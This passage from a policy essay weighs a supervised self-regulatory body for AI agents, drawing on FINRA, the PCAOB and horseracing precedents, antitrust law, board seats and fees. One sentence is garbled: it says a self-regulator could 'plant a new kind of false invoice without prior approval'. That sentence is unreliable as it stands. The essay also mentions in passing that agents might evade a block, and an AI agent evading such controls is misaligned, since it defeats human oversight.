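Congress could also accept that the body is governmental. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American companies, is a nonprofit corporation that pays its staff outside the civil service scale and is funded mainly by fees from companies. The SEC appoints its board members. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld those appointments, though it made the members easier to remove. A similar board for AI would answer most of Morgan's objection, but it would no longer be self-regulation,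 since the industry would have no seats.

### Does government control make self-regulation slow?

The Cato Institute argues that a private regulator under little government control exercises public power without answering to the public, while more control removes much of the speed that justified self-regulation. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door" that he hoped never to use. In Cato's account, that power was no longer held in reserve after Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975.

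One reply is that an agency can approve decisions quickly and still have the control the law requires. If the FTC had spent two hours approving each of the roughly 2,400 horseracing decisions that Texas counted, the work would have taken one full-time official a little over two years, about as long as the authority took to make the decisions. So approving ordinary cases needn't delay them much. But an official who spends two hours on a case will nearly always agree with the people who spent weeks on it, so quick approval might satisfy a court without making the self-regulator much more accountable.

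Cato replies that the procedure should depend on the consequences of the decision. Experts could update tests continuously, but a decision to exclude a company would take effect only after a prompt review by the agency. Congress could set deadlines for these reviews and decide whether a company may keep operating under temporary safeguards during the review.

This would let a self-regulator for AI agents plant a new kind of false invoice without prior approval. A small fine might take effect after 30 days unless the agency objected, and a ban on using agents would need a hearing. If an AI agent were about to do serious harm, the agency could order the company to stop it at once, since the doctrine doesn't limit the government's own officials.

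The dilemma is therefore most serious for new binding duties and for exclusion from the market. Self-regulators haven't been especially fast at making binding rules, so close supervision of those rules would slow rulemaking less than the argument implies.

Cato would go further and create several private bodies, each answering to an agency that already knows the subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and a biological risk body to the health department. This would make it harder for a self-regulator to mislead its supervisor. The arrangement would work better for regulating dangerous abilities than for regulating human supervision, because an agent that pays a wholesaler's bills doesn't obviously fall under either body.

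### When rivals agree on limits

If the leading developers agreed that none of their agents would pay a new account without a person's approval, customers might benefit. But competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they sell, and antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good motives would not by themselves make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the broadcasters' defence of their code failed for a similar reason.

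The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A common log format or a test for a stop button hardly restricts competition. A limit on each reviewer's workload would raise every company's costs, and an agreement to delay new models would keep products from customers. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no statute or agency behind it, so it would be safer if it set only log formats and tests.

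Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. The exemption should cover only rules that the agency has approved, so that members can't use safety meetings to discuss prices. The Supreme Court applied a similar limit in 1963, when it let a Texas dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to him without giving him a hearing, and the SEC had no power to review that decision. Agency supervision therefore helps an SRO under antitrust law as well as under the Constitution.

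Thomas also suggests starting without new legislation, by using the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The government must first find a possible threat to national defence or preparedness, which is easier to show for a model that helps with cyberattacks than for an agent that pays bills carelessly.

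Developers could refuse to join such an agreement, so Thomas would make compliance a condition of selling to the federal government. That might persuade a developer with large government contracts to join, but it wouldn't affect a wholesaler that sells only to shops.

### Board seats, money and membership

FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, but an AI self-regulator might begin with only a handful of developers. Joseph Hoefer's Washington Examiner article warns that such a small membership makes capture more likely, meaning the regulator would come to serve the companies it regulates. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* says that self-regulated industries have an incentive to treat their weaker members unfairly and to loosen their own rules.

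Self-regulators usually protect their independence by giving outsiders a majority on the board. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and the horseracing authority has five outsiders and four industry members. Thomas would give outsiders a majority of two or three seats on an AI board. Under FINRA's definition, a public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member. That requirement may be harder to apply to AI, because many qualified people work for companies that buy the leading models or for universities that receive money from the models' developers.

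Thomas would also require each new outside governor to win the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the outside governors. If there were five industry governors, any three could block a candidate. This would keep out candidates the industry doesn't respect, but also those it fears. The agency could reduce this problem by filling any seat that stayed empty for, say, 90 days.

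Members would elect the industry's governors. If 12 developers filled each of five seats by majority vote, an alliance of seven could win all five. If each developer instead had a single vote and the five candidates with the most votes won, any three developers could guarantee one seat by backing the same candidate.

Thomas's charge on computing providers would reduce the influence that large developers gain by paying membership fees, although some providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models. He would have the law set upper and lower limits on the rate, leaving less room to bargain over it. The formula also needs a good justification. In April 2026 a federal court ruled that the horseracing authority's fees, which it based on each state's prize money, were unlawful (Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026)).

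Existing members shouldn't decide who else must join, because they could set the membership threshold low enough to burden new rivals or just high enough to exempt themselves. Thomas and Hoefer both want the government to control the threshold. Thomas would also let the agency name individual companies that arranged their affairs to stay below it.

Thomas argues that membership would cost little compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model. That is probably right for developers, but not for businesses that use agents. If keeping logs, running stop tests and answering examiners cost $50,000 a year, that would be 0.005% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 1% for a wholesaler with $5 million. If the wholesaler's margins were thin, that could be a large part of its profit.

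Hoefer would avoid this by leaving out ordinary deployers, but then nobody would have to supervise the wholesaler's agent. A better rule would make the software company supply the log and the stop test with its product and spread the cost over all its customers. The wholesaler would still have to approve risky payments, but this would take little time if it has few of them. Three changed bank accounts a week, for example, would take its manager about 15 minutes.

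### Objections that design can't fully meet

On 16 September, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to set stricter rules. The letter doesn't mention SROs, but a supervised SRO would meet some of these demands. Its standards would be binding and need an agency's approval, and Congress could leave state laws alone.

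The signatories might object that companies would still write the first draft. An agency with too few experts of its own would struggle to spot what the draft left out, and most supervising agencies already defer to their SROs. Thomas's agency could impose its own rule instead, but only if it had staff who could write one. Congress could reserve part of the charge on computing power for the agency's engineers, though it would have to let the agency pay them far more than most civil servants earn.

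Political independence is also hard to design. Thomas values an SRO partly because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies but couldn't remove the SRO's board. But the doctrine requires the agency overseeing the SRO to have the final say, so a president who opposed a rule could have the agency reject it, even if the board were independent.

The argument for letting companies write a rule depends on how much inside knowledge the rule requires. Developers know better than anyone how an agent might evade a block, so they should help design the tests. But Congress doesn't need their expertise to require a named employee who can stop an agent, or a recorded decision before a payment to a new account. If Congress put those duties in the statute, AI companies couldn't weaken them by writing the first draft, and nobody could challenge them as rules made by a private body.
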